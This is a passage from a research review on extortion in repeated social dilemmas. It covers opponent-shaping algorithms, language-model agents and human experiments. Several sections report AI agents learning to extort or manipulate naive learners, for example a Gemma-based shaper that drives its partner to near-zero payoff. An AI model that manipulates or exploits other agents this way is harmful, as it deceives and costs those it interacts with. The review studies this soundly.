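| M-FOS | M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

LOLA earns more than a naive learner does when the two play each other, but less than it would from mutual cooperation. M-FOS earns more than the mutual-cooperation payoff and leaves the naive learner with less than it would have earned by always defecting. A fixed extortion strategy cannot push an opponent's payoff that low, but M-FOS can because it changes strategy faster than the naive learner adapts. It plays tit for tat until the learner is cooperative, then alternates between a strategy close to extortion and outright defection.

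To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS an opponent that could see its next strategy and calculate the best response. M-FOS then settled on a strategy close to ZD extortion, with payoffs lying almost on a straight line. Its payoff averaged 1.29, what a fixed extortioner with χ = 3 would earn from an unconditional cooperator in this game. Lu and colleagues believe M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover ZD extortion.

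The result against LOLA is less robust. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS by two methods and reported the better score. That score, 1.27, came from a genetic algorithm, which mutates many candidate programs and keeps the best. With reinforcement learning, which makes moves more likely if they lead to higher rewards, M-FOS scored 0.97 and LOLA scored 0.98.

### When two shapers meet

Two fixed extortioners earn nothing from each other, but two programs that have learned to extort can keep learning and sometimes end up cooperating, as the M-FOS pair did. Whether they do depends on how they learned to extort and which opponents they still meet.

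LOLA players assume that their opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two of them meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each player expects to influence the other without adapting in return. Two LOLA players usually still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they do very badly in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each does best if only the other swerves. When Lu and colleagues set the payoff for a crash at −100, each LOLA player kept going straight to teach the other to swerve, and they averaged −85.96.

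In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues investigated when mutual extortion turns into cooperation. They used the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, memory-one strategies, and exact payoff calculations. A shaper trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even if it started by always defecting. When two such shapers trained against each other, both became cooperative.

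The results on small changes in strategy suggest why. In the example with χ = 2, an extortioner who became slightly more cooperative towards another extortioner gained 0.1 and gave its opponent 0.2. In a population of two imitators, this change would tend to disappear because the player who made it ends up with a lower payoff than its opponent. A learner that considers only its own payoff keeps the change because that payoff rises. If both players learn this way, each extortioner's rule rewards the other for cooperating more.

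However, the shapers had to learn extortion first. Meulemans and colleagues found that shapers trained only with other shapers never escaped mutual defection, but those trained in a mixed group with naive learners learned to cooperate with one another. The shapers had an incentive to move from defection to extortion when playing naive learners, and from extortion to cooperation when playing each other.

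LOLA can also get stuck in mutual extortion. Meulemans and colleagues varied how many of the opponent's learning steps it anticipated. With only a few steps, pairs cooperated. With many, both players got low payoffs. To test whether they had simply learned to defect, the researchers fixed a strategy from a pair that looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The strategy extorted the learner, so the pair had done badly because each player was trying to extort the other. Each was planning for an opponent that would give in after 20 naive learning steps, but its actual opponent was not learning naively.

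The main findings also held for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning with a new algorithm, COALA-PG. When their training group included both naive learners and other networks of their own kind, these networks extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind they faced. With the training rule from M-FOS, the whole group defected. Lu and colleagues had obtained cooperation with that rule by using exact payoffs, which are rarely available outside simple games.

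In a second game, two players collected apples that grew faster if someone cleaned a nearby river. Networks trained with COALA-PG got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but the partners still earned more than they did with networks trained by other methods. Meulemans and colleagues trained mixed groups, but every match in these experiments was between two players.

### Learning within a match

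All these naive learners improve by changing their stored strategy between matches. Some neural networks can also adapt during a match, without the network itself changing, by using earlier moves as evidence about the opponent. This is called in-context learning, and language models do it too.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that the ability to adapt to an opponent during a match can make a network vulnerable to extortion. They used matches of 100 rounds and repeated each experiment ten times. First they trained a network against random memory-one strategies until it could work out which one it faced and find a good response during the match. They then fixed this network and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt. When two networks that had learned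 to extort trained against each other, both became more cooperative, first within matches and then in their stored strategies.

The separate stages were unnecessary. Weis and colleagues also trained networks from the start in a mixed pool, where each network played half its matches against another learning network and half against a random memory-one strategy. These networks learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms tested. They learned to defect if they trained only against another learning network, or if they were told at the start of each match whom they were facing. A network that already knows its opponent's strategy does not need to adapt during the match, so an extortioner has little to exploit.

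Like the earlier studies, this one involved only two players at a time. Every match had a fixed length, which in theory gives rational players no reason to cooperate. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as a good approximation of an endless game for networks as small as theirs, but more capable programs might learn to defect near the end.

### Language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. They called the dilemma's moves A and B to make it harder for the models to rely on what they had read about it. In all three games, average rewards fell to the level of greedy play, even though language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about cooperation.

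Piche and colleagues then used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. An agent's advantage, written A, is how much better a move turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

Here 1 is the agent being trained, 2 is its opponent, γ gives less weight to the more distant past, and β controls the strength of the shaping. The sum is positive if the agent has recently done well, which makes moves that help the opponent more likely. If the agent has done badly, moves that hurt the opponent become more likely.

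The trained models cooperated with each other and punished greedy opponents. When Piche and colleagues fixed one of them and trained a naive model against it, the naive model learned to cooperate instead of exploiting it. By contrast, greedy models could exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, run at a low reasoning setting. Advantage Alignment requires access to the other agent's rewards during training, but not afterward.

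Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a shaper to get as much as possible from a naive learner, with both using copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The learner updated after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated after five such games and saw a running count of the outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners playing each other averaged 1.00 each, the payoff for mutual defection. Against a naive learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The shaper cut back its cooperation sharply at first, held it steady for a time to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further.

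Like M-FOS, the shaper harmed the learner more than ZD extortion can. The learner would have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so it had failed to learn that cooperating no longer benefited it. Shapers did about equally well against learners that began by cooperating 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving a naive learner extra information about past moves did not produce the same effect, so the shaper's advantage did not come from information alone.

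Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the reward function of the shaper so that the shaper earned most from mutual cooperation. The naive learner's reward function stayed the same, and its average reward rose to 2.86. The same shaping method can therefore help or harm the learner, depending on the shaper's rewards.

The shapers in the two studies of language models also trained against different opponents. Piche and colleagues' models played against current and earlier versions of themselves, while Garcia Segura and colleagues' shapers played only against naive learners. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, training only against naive learners also produced extortion. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test two shapers against each other, and they used only one small model, which chose between two moves without discussion.

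### More than two learners

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studied shaping in groups of three to five. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 2 for each opponent who cooperates and 1 for defecting. In each round, every player chose one move that applied to all the others. An episode lasted 100 rounds, and naive learners updated after each of 1,000 episodes.

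A single shaper exploited its naive partners in all three-player games, including a stag hunt and a snowdrift game. In larger groups, its success varied more, and total payoffs exceeded those of a group of naive learners by a smaller margin. This fits earlier results on group games, where a player cannot reward one person's cooperation without rewarding everyone else.

In the prisoner's dilemma, total payoffs were highest when about a third of the players were shapers. They fell when shapers became the majority and exploited the few remaining naive learners too heavily. In the snowdrift game, which needs only one cooperator, adding shapers raised the total payoff.

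We can learn little from these results about what happens when shapers compete, because Souly and colleagues trained the shapers in teams. They tested many groups of shapers against the same naive learners and based each new generation on the most successful groups, so each shaper had evolved alongside its partners.

Advantage Alignment also extends to larger groups. In the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), an agent adds up the advantages of all the others and multiplies the total by its own recent success. Every other agent's advantage gets the same weight, so the formula does not by itself single out whoever helped or harmed the agent.

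Larger populations can also help selfish learners. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) modelled learners who meet many partners briefly instead of staying in fixed pairs. These brief meetings could reverse the direction of learning. In large populations with some choice of partner, selfish learners could reach the best possible payoffs in repeated social dilemmas. Extortion would also be harder, since learners would have little time to adapt to any one extortioner.

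## How people respond to extortion, and what refusal achieves

A program that learns only to increase its own payoff comes to cooperate with an extortioner whose strategy is fixed, because it earns more the more it cooperates. People have the same incentive, but many refuse to cooperate, even when refusing costs them money.

### Sixty rounds against an unknown opponent

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 first-year biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. Mutual cooperation paid each side 30 cents and mutual defection 10 cents. If only one side defected, it got 50 cents and the other got nothing. Two programs were extortionate, with χ = 3 and χ = 1.5, and two were generous, with the same two values of χ. The students did not know that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. According to McAvoy and colleagues, who later reanalysed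 the data, the students were told only that they were "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds."

| Program | Students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate, χ = 3 | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| Extortionate, χ = 1.5 | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| Generous, χ = 1.5 | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Generous, χ = 3 | 16 | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs outscored the students but earned less than the generous programs, which let the students finish ahead. Excluding a €10 participation fee, students averaged about 13 cents per round against the stronger extortioner and 28 cents against its generous counterpart. If they had always cooperated with the stronger extortioner, they would have earned 19 cents per round and the program would have earned 37.

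Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones. With the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs, the rise from 30% to 40% was not statistically significant, and a third of these students refused to cooperate at all in the last ten rounds. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated in 10% fewer of the rounds lost about 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

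Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski considered whether the students had too little time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. They thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the generous programs were just as hard to work out and offered similar incentives. More than half the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

Simple reciprocity could also explain most of the difference. Students cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. A student who followed these probabilities against all four programs would, in the long run, cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones. An extortioner starts by defecting and never cooperates after mutual defection, so someone who mostly copies the opponent's last move will often defect without noticing that the terms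 are unfair. This estimate is rough because the probabilities are averages over all the programs and may already reflect differences in how students treated them.

### When extortion earned more than generosity

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students at Zhejiang University. They used the two programs with χ = 3 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, which they later converted to cash. They varied the number of rounds and whether students knew that they were playing a computer. Those who did not know were told only that they had a fixed opponent. Each program played 32 students in each condition:

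| Rounds | Students knew it was a computer | Program that earned more |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate |

In the last condition, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than the 3 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

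The two studies are consistent, because Wang and colleagues also found that generosity earned more under the conditions of the 2014 experiment. Their results suggest that more rounds alone would not have made extortion succeed in that experiment. When students played 500 rounds without knowing that their opponent was a computer, their cooperation with the extortioner fell over time. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine, and that they need many rounds to learn how a partly random rule responds to them.

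Part of the reversal came from the generous program's low score. Students who knew they were playing a computer cooperated with it in only 65% of the 500 rounds, although they would have earned more by always cooperating. The extortioner's average over the whole match was also slightly below 3, so a fair program whose partners fully cooperated would have done at least as well. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would give in to a person who followed a fixed rule.

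### People with the power to replace a partner

The extortioners in these experiments were programs that could not change their strategy. In Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, people could choose whether to extort. In each group, one student, the central player, played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners for 60 rounds. Twenty-nine of the 46 groups also had a spare student, who earned nothing while waiting. Every ten rounds, the central player in these groups could replace one partner with the spare student. All 167 students knew the rules and saw every decision, and the payoffs were the same as in the 2014 experiment.

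Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski counted a central player as an extortioner if that player cooperated at least 10% less than the partners did and the less cooperative partner earned less than the other partner. Only one of the 17 central players who could not replace a partner met both conditions, compared with 13 of the 29 who could. Those 13 averaged 27.1 cents per game and round, and their partners averaged 16.1. In the other 16 groups where the central player could replace a partner, both sides averaged 22.1 cents.

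That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of extorting, because the definition picks out players who cooperated less than their partners, and such players tend to finish ahead. Comparing the two kinds of group is safer. Central players averaged 24.3 cents when they could replace partners and 20.7 cents when they could not, while their partners' earnings did not differ significantly.

The power to replace a partner weakens refusal in two ways. A refuser can no longer count on the 10 cents from mutual defection, because a replaced player earns nothing. The extortioner also loses less, because someone more willing may soon take the refuser's place. Partners who had cooperated in half the rounds or fewer were replaced 51% of the time, compared with 17% for the others. In questionnaires, many replaced partners said they regretted their early defections.

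In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) also found that the rules of the game affect whether extortion works. Their subjects tried to extort one another but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, these attempts ended cooperation.

### Representatives who contribute less

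People also give in when refusal could cost them nearly everything. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had 630 students play a game modelled on climate negotiations. Each student started with €40, and over ten rounds the group had to pay an average of €20 per person into a common fund. If the group missed its target, everyone had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Some groups had six players, some had 18, and others had 18 divided into six "countries", each with a representative who decided how much to pay. Every group played three games, and after each of the first two, countries could re-elect or replace their representatives.

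Representatives who kept their places after the first game had paid less than those who lost them. After the second game this difference was no longer significant, but voters favoured candidates who promised to pay less than their share. Selfish players, defined as those who paid less than the average needed, were more common among representatives than in ordinary groups of six.

The others made up the shortfall in 73 of the 135 games. They had a reason to, since missing the target could lose them everything. Suppose three of six players pay €18 each instead of €20. If the other three pay €22 each, the group reaches its target and those three keep €18 each. If they pay only €20, they each have €20 left but a 90% chance of losing it, so they can expect only €2. In the prisoner's dilemma with χ = 3, by contrast, refusing completely costs about 9 cents a round.

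Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners because they paid less, most of them acted the same way from game to game, and others often compensated. But someone who always paid the same small amount could also meet these conditions. The target gives others a reason to compensate, whether or not the selfish player rewards them. The game therefore shows that people will accept unequal shares to avoid a large loss, but not that the selfish players used conditional rules like those of Press and Dyson. In groups of 18 without representatives, larger shortfalls did not lead the others to pay significantly more.

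### A bonus for finishing ahead

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) gave people a direct reason to outscore their partners. They had 102 students play 49 rounds in pairs, with the same payoffs as in the 2014 experiment. In some pairs, one randomly chosen player could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In others, either player could win it.

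| | Pairs | Cooperation | Rounds of mutual defection | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 15 | 55% | 24% | 23.1 cents |
| One player could win it | 18 | 35% | 46% | 18.9 cents |
| Either player could win it | 18 | 35% | 45% | 19.0 cents |

In an experiment by Becks and Milinski, ten of the 18 players with the sole chance of a bonus won it. Across the two bonus conditions, the researchers identified 19 players who behaved roughly like extortioners. Their partners sometimes defected in response, but the extortioners did not become more willing to return cooperation later in the game. The extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players in the control pairs, and came out ahead only because of the bonus. Becks and Milinski selected these 19 players partly for finishing at least 10% ahead, so the results don't show how often attempts at extortion fail.

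Such a bonus recreates the incentives of a very small population, where outscoring an opponent matters because players copy each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen's corrected payoff shows how closely the two are related. In a population of N, selection favours players as if each were trying to maximise

$$\pi_{\text{own}} - \frac{1}{N-1}\,\pi_{\text{opponent}}$$

Now suppose that a player in any population gets a bonus of k for each unit by which it leads its opponent. It will try to maximise

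$$\pi_{\text{own}} + k(\pi_{\text{own}} - \pi_{\text{opponent}})$$

The two aims rank outcomes in the same order if N = 2 + 1/k, where N is the population size and k is the bonus for each unit of lead. A bonus of 1 therefore has the same effect as a population of three, and a bonus of 1/8 has the same effect as a population of ten. As k becomes very large, only the lead matters, as in a population of two.

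The bonus also gives the other player a reason to refuse, if that player can win it too. With χ = 2, every unit the other player gains by yielding puts the extortioner one unit further ahead. At k = 1 the two effects cancel out, so yielding brings no net gain. The experiment paid a single sum for a lead of 10%, so it only approximates the situation in small populations. A partner who always defected could have kept an extortioner from winning the bonus, but would have earned little more than the 10 cents per round from mutual defection.

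### Making a fairer offer the extortioner's best reply

In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, a partner who always cooperates earns 1.14 per round and the extortioner earns 2.29. If the partner always defects, both earn zero. A partner who refuses therefore gives up 1.14 per round to make the extortioner lose 2.29, and can recover this loss only if the extortioner changes its strategy.

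Constant defection is a poor way to bring about that change, because the extortioner earns zero however large a share it demands. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) looked for fixed strategies that reward an extortioner for demanding less. They call a strategy unbending if an extortioner's payoff against it falls whenever χ rises and doesn't depend on φ, which controls how readily the extortioner changes its move. An extortioner maximizing its payoff will then reduce χ towards 1, which makes it play tit for tat and leads to mutual cooperation.

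Generous strategies are unbending. When an extortioner with factor χ plays a generous player with factor g, each enforces a line, and their payoffs lie where the lines cross. In the donation game, Chen and Fu's formula gives the extortioner

$$\pi_X = \frac{(b-c)\,\chi\,(g-1)}{\chi g - 1}$$

and its opponent 1/χ times as much. With g = 2, the extortioner's payoff falls from 2 towards 1 as χ grows.

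Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, give exact conditions for other unbending strategies in the donation game. With b = 3 and c = 1, one of their examples is (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4). This strategy continues mutual cooperation, forgives a defection two times in three, keeps defecting after taking advantage of a cooperator, and cooperates a quarter of the time after mutual defection. The table gives the extortioner's payoff, with its opponent's in brackets:

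| Extortion factor χ | vs always cooperate | vs (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4) | vs generous player with χ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit for tat) | 2.00 (2.00) | 2.00 (2.00) | 2.00 (2.00) |
| 2 | 2.29 (1.14) | 1.44 (0.72) | 1.33 (0.67) |
| 5 | 2.50 (0.50) | 1.32 (0.26) | 1.11 (0.22) |
| 10 | 2.58 (0.26) | 1.29 (0.13) | 1.05 (0.11) |

An extortioner gains by demanding more from an unconditional cooperator, but not from either unbending player. WSLS is not unbending in the donation game, where an extortioner's payoff against it rises from 0.84 at χ = 2 towards 1.14 as χ grows.

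The argument fails if the extortioner never adapts. Against a fixed extortioner with χ = 2, the player using (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4) earns 0.72 per round, 0.42 less than it would by yielding. If the game is long enough that the time the extortioner takes to adjust can be ignored, this strategy beats yielding only if the extortioner has more than about a one-in-three chance of becoming fair. Tit for tat earns nothing from an extortioner that does not adapt, so that chance must be at least 57% for it to match yielding.

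A player with a fixed strategy does well against one that adapts, both in Press and Dyson's analysis, where the fixed player is the extortioner, and in Chen and Fu's, where it is the extortioner's opponent. Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different speeds and found that an unbending player could still bring about fairness if it stayed partly unbending. They caution that real players may find it hard to recognise extortion and may give up resisting too quickly.

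Some adapting opponents end up defecting against an unbending player. Suppose the adapting player cooperates with probability p after the unbending player cooperates and never after it defects. If the unbending player uses the strategy (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4), small increases in p raise the adapting player's payoff only when p is already above 1/5. Below that, the adapting player learns to always defect, earning 1.29 per round while the unbending player loses 0.43. Extortioners of this type avoid the trap because they start with p above 1/3, but defectors fall into it. An unbending player can remove the trap by cooperating after mutual defection with probability at most 1/6.

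### Who pays and who benefits

When an extortioner uses the same rule with many partners, one partner's refusal can help the others. Suppose that a share r of an extortioner's partners refuse to cooperate until it plays fair, and the rest yield. With χ = 2, the extortioner averages 16/7 × (1 − r) per partner. By playing fair it would earn 2 from all of them, so fairness pays better once

$$\frac{16}{7}(1-r) < 2, \quad \text{that is, once} \quad r > \frac{1}{8}$$

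With the payoffs of the 2014 experiment, an extortioner with χ = 3 earns less than mutual cooperation would pay if more than 27% of opponents refuse completely and the rest always cooperate. For χ = 1.5, the threshold is 13%. By the end of the experiment, a third of the students facing extortionate programs refused completely, which helps explain why those programs did worse than the generous ones.

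Among the partners, only those who refuse lose anything from this pressure. Each refuser loses 1.14 per round until the extortioner changes its rule, then gains 0.86 per round. Partners who yielded gain the same 0.86 without the earlier loss. If an extortioner has 80 partners, more than ten must refuse to make fairness strictly better for the extortioner, so one partner's decision matters only if exactly ten others refuse. In all other cases, that partner earns more by yielding. Each partner therefore does best to leave refusal to the others, although everyone would gain if enough of them refused.

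Unbending strategies spread the loss over more partners than complete refusal does, but the total loss is the same. A player using the unbending strategy (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4) gives up only 0.42 per round, but about 34% of the partners have to use it before fairness earns the extortioner more than extortion does. Extortion earns the extortioner 0.29 more per partner than fairness would, and under its own rule the extortioner loses 2 for every 1 its partners give up. The partners must therefore give up an average of 0.14 each to cancel its gain.

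Free riding is less of a problem if the extortioner sets terms for each partner separately. A refuser who wins fair treatment then keeps the benefit, but the extortioner can still extort everyone else.

Resistance seems to do better in simulations. In a population of 100 with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Chen and Fu found that unbending strategies were more common than average and that extortioners almost disappeared under strong selection. The unbending strategy (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12) earns 1.5 against an extortioner with χ = 2, who earns 2, but it earns 3 against itself. When these are the only two strategies, selection favours the unbending one in any population of three or more, so refusers can spread without any extortioner becoming fairer.

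However, these simulations barely test the free-rider problem, which requires extortioners, refusers and players who yield to be present at once. Chen and Fu assumed that mutations were so rare that at most two strategies were present at a time, as did Chen and colleagues in their calculations for a lattice. In the running example, an unconditional cooperator earns 0.42 more from each extortioner than a player who resists by using (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4), and without mistakes both earn 2 from everyone else. With all three present, selection would therefore favour the cooperator over the player who resists.

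Occasional mistakes can protect the resister. Like WSLS, a player using (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4) who defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator keeps defecting until another mistake. If mistakes are very rare, the player averages about 2.5 against cooperators, who average less than 0.5. Generous players do not exploit cooperators this way, so they remain exposed to free riders.

### Mutual punishment while refusal spreads

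A simple model of buyers and sellers shows how often refusal leaves both sides with nothing. Suppose a share x of sellers extort with χ = 2 and the rest play fair. A share r of buyers refuse to cooperate with extorting sellers but cooperate with fair ones, and the other buyers always cooperate. If buyers and sellers meet at random, a share xr of matches pair an extorting seller with a refusing buyer, and both then defect and earn nothing. These matches are rare if either extortion or refusal is rare, but make up a quarter of all matches if half the sellers extort and half the buyers refuse.

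If both populations copy whoever earns more on their own side, the replicator equation gives

$$\dot{x} = \tfrac{2}{7}\,x(1-x)(1-8r), \qquad \dot{r} = -\tfrac{8}{7}\,x\,r(1-r)$$

The right-hand side of the second equation is negative as long as some people extort and some refuse, so refusal cannot spread through imitation of better-paid buyers. Some other motive has to make it common, such as the concern for equality that students reported in 2014. Extortion dies out only if it does so before the share of refusers falls to 1/8.

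If half the sellers extort at first and both sides adapt at the same speed, more than 52% of buyers must start out refusing for extortion to disappear. With that many refusing, over a quarter of matches initially end in mutual punishment. If buyers adapt a tenth as fast as sellers, 23% is enough, and about 11% of matches initially end in mutual punishment. Slow adaptation helps the buyers here much as it helped the hosts extort their symbionts. The model leaves out sellers who always defect, so it cannot be used to tell whether the fair outcome would last.

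Unbending buyers would punish less severely. When (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4) plays an extortioner with χ = 2, both players defect in 31% of rounds instead of all of them. In the buyer and seller model, mutual punishment stops once extortion has disappeared or every buyer has given in, so a low rate of punishment could mean either that refusal has worked or that nobody is refusing any more.

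## What the results suggest about populations of AI agents

Whether extortion spreads among AI agents depends on which agents the extortioners meet, which ones copy them and which ones adapt to them. Researchers have begun to study evolving populations of agents built on large language models, but none of the populations described here included a strategy designed to extort. The closest evidence comes from aggressive strategies in such populations and from matches between single models and opponents that always use a fixed extortion strategy.

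### Strategies written by language models

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles, and GPT-4o turned them into programs. The researchers then formed populations of 12 players. Each player was aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and drew a random strategy of that kind for every match of 1,000 rounds. At each step, the researchers picked one player to copy, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced a random player.

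When the population began with four players of each attitude, aggression took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. If payoffs had made no difference, it would have taken over in 33%. GPT-4o's strategies earned the following averages per round, before and after the model criticised and rewrote them:

| | Aggressive vs cooperative | Cooperative vs aggressive | Aggressive vs aggressive | Cooperative vs cooperative |
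|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.81 | 3.00 |
| Rewritten | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.20 | 2.99 |

In the first row, the aggressive strategies earned 1.09 more than P against cooperative opponents, who earned 0.55 more than P. An extortioner with χ = 2 would enforce the same two-to-one split, but two such extortioners would earn only 1 each against each other, while the aggressive strategies earned 1.81 against each other. The figures are also averages over many pairs of strategies, so they do not show that any single strategy enforced a ratio.

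The original aggressive strategies are harder to displace than extortioners, because a cooperative newcomer earned 1.55 from them, less than they earned from each other. The rewritten ones are vulnerable in the same way as extortioners, because a cooperative newcomer earned 2.53 from them and they earned only 2.20 from each other. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, aggression took over in 66% of runs with the original strategies and 49% with the rewritten ones. If neither type had an advantage, the figure would be 67%. With either version, a lone aggressive newcomer among cooperative players would start with an advantage only in a population of two.

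Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Gemini (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash). From an equal start, aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped, the range rose to 14% to 40%, and aggression did better with every model and prompt. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes help aggression because an opponent cannot tell whether a defection was deliberate.

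Both studies used populations small enough for extortion to be worth testing. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues with the same payoffs, selection favoured extortion in populations of up to about 20.

### Models that choose every move

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had language models choose each move during the match. Six of their seven tournaments had 24 players, starting with two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. After each phase, they multiplied the number of players using a strategy by the square of its score per move relative to the average for all strategies, then rounded to keep the population at 24. The table shows how many of each remained in the fifth and last phase of five tournaments:

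| Models | Chance that a match ends after each round | Google model | OpenAI model | Suspicious tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 16 | 0 | 8 |

Suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round, is the closest of the ten classic strategies to extortion, though with these payoffs it does not fix an exact ratio. It declined when matches were long and did well when they were very short. The short matches did not favour extortion itself, because extortion requires more than a 50% chance of a further round with these payoffs, and the chance was only 25%. Gemini survived by almost always defecting. Each tournament ran only once, so small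 differences between the rows may be due to chance.

The last tournament had 20 players and added Claude 3 Haiku. Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded how often each model cooperated after each outcome, which allows a rough check for extortion. All three models cooperated about 99% of the time after mutual cooperation. An extortioner with χ = 2 that did the same would also have to cooperate after more than 90% of its opponent's defections. Gemini did so after 9%, GPT-4o mini after 47% and Claude after 63%. These figures are averages over all opponents, so a model could still have extorted a few weak ones. Knight and colleagues found this pattern among strategies trained for high scores.

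### Extortioners against language models

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested extortion, but without selection. They had five small open models play against two extortionate and two generous programs adapted from the 2014 experiment with students. Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each program.

Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. On average they cooperated 29 percentage points more often with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, compared with a gap of 34 points for the students. Against the extortioners, both sides usually ended up near the payoff for mutual defection. The other two models, which did not reason in writing first, treated the generous and extortionate programs similarly. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, cooperated more often after its opponent had exploited it than after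 mutual cooperation.

The reasoning models may have refused to yield because of short-sighted calculation rather than a sense of fairness. Qwen3-8B often defected after calculating the best move for a single round. When Jung and colleagues reminded it that this might not give the highest total, it cooperated more steadily with generous programs, but its cooperation with extortioners still collapsed quickly. Thirty rounds may have been too few for it to learn that yielding would raise its total. Students who knew they were playing a computer needed hundreds of rounds to become more cooperative.

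Other experiments with fixed opponents reveal less about extortion. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested language models against 240 classical strategies but did not report results for extortioners separately. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), persistent defectors lowered cooperation in five-round games with all three models tested.

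### Hundreds of users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the population consisted of 512 simulated users. Each user chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or collective, meaning that it should put the group first. The model then supplied a program that played 20-round games in groups. Users compared their payoff with that of one random other user and copied that user's choices according to the usual imitation formula. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best:

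| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The population had 512 users in every case, so the collapse in cooperation came from the size of the groups, not the size of the population, and a large population did not prevent it. Each agent saw only how many others had cooperated, so it could not reward, punish or extort a particular partner. The selfish programs that spread were mostly free riders.

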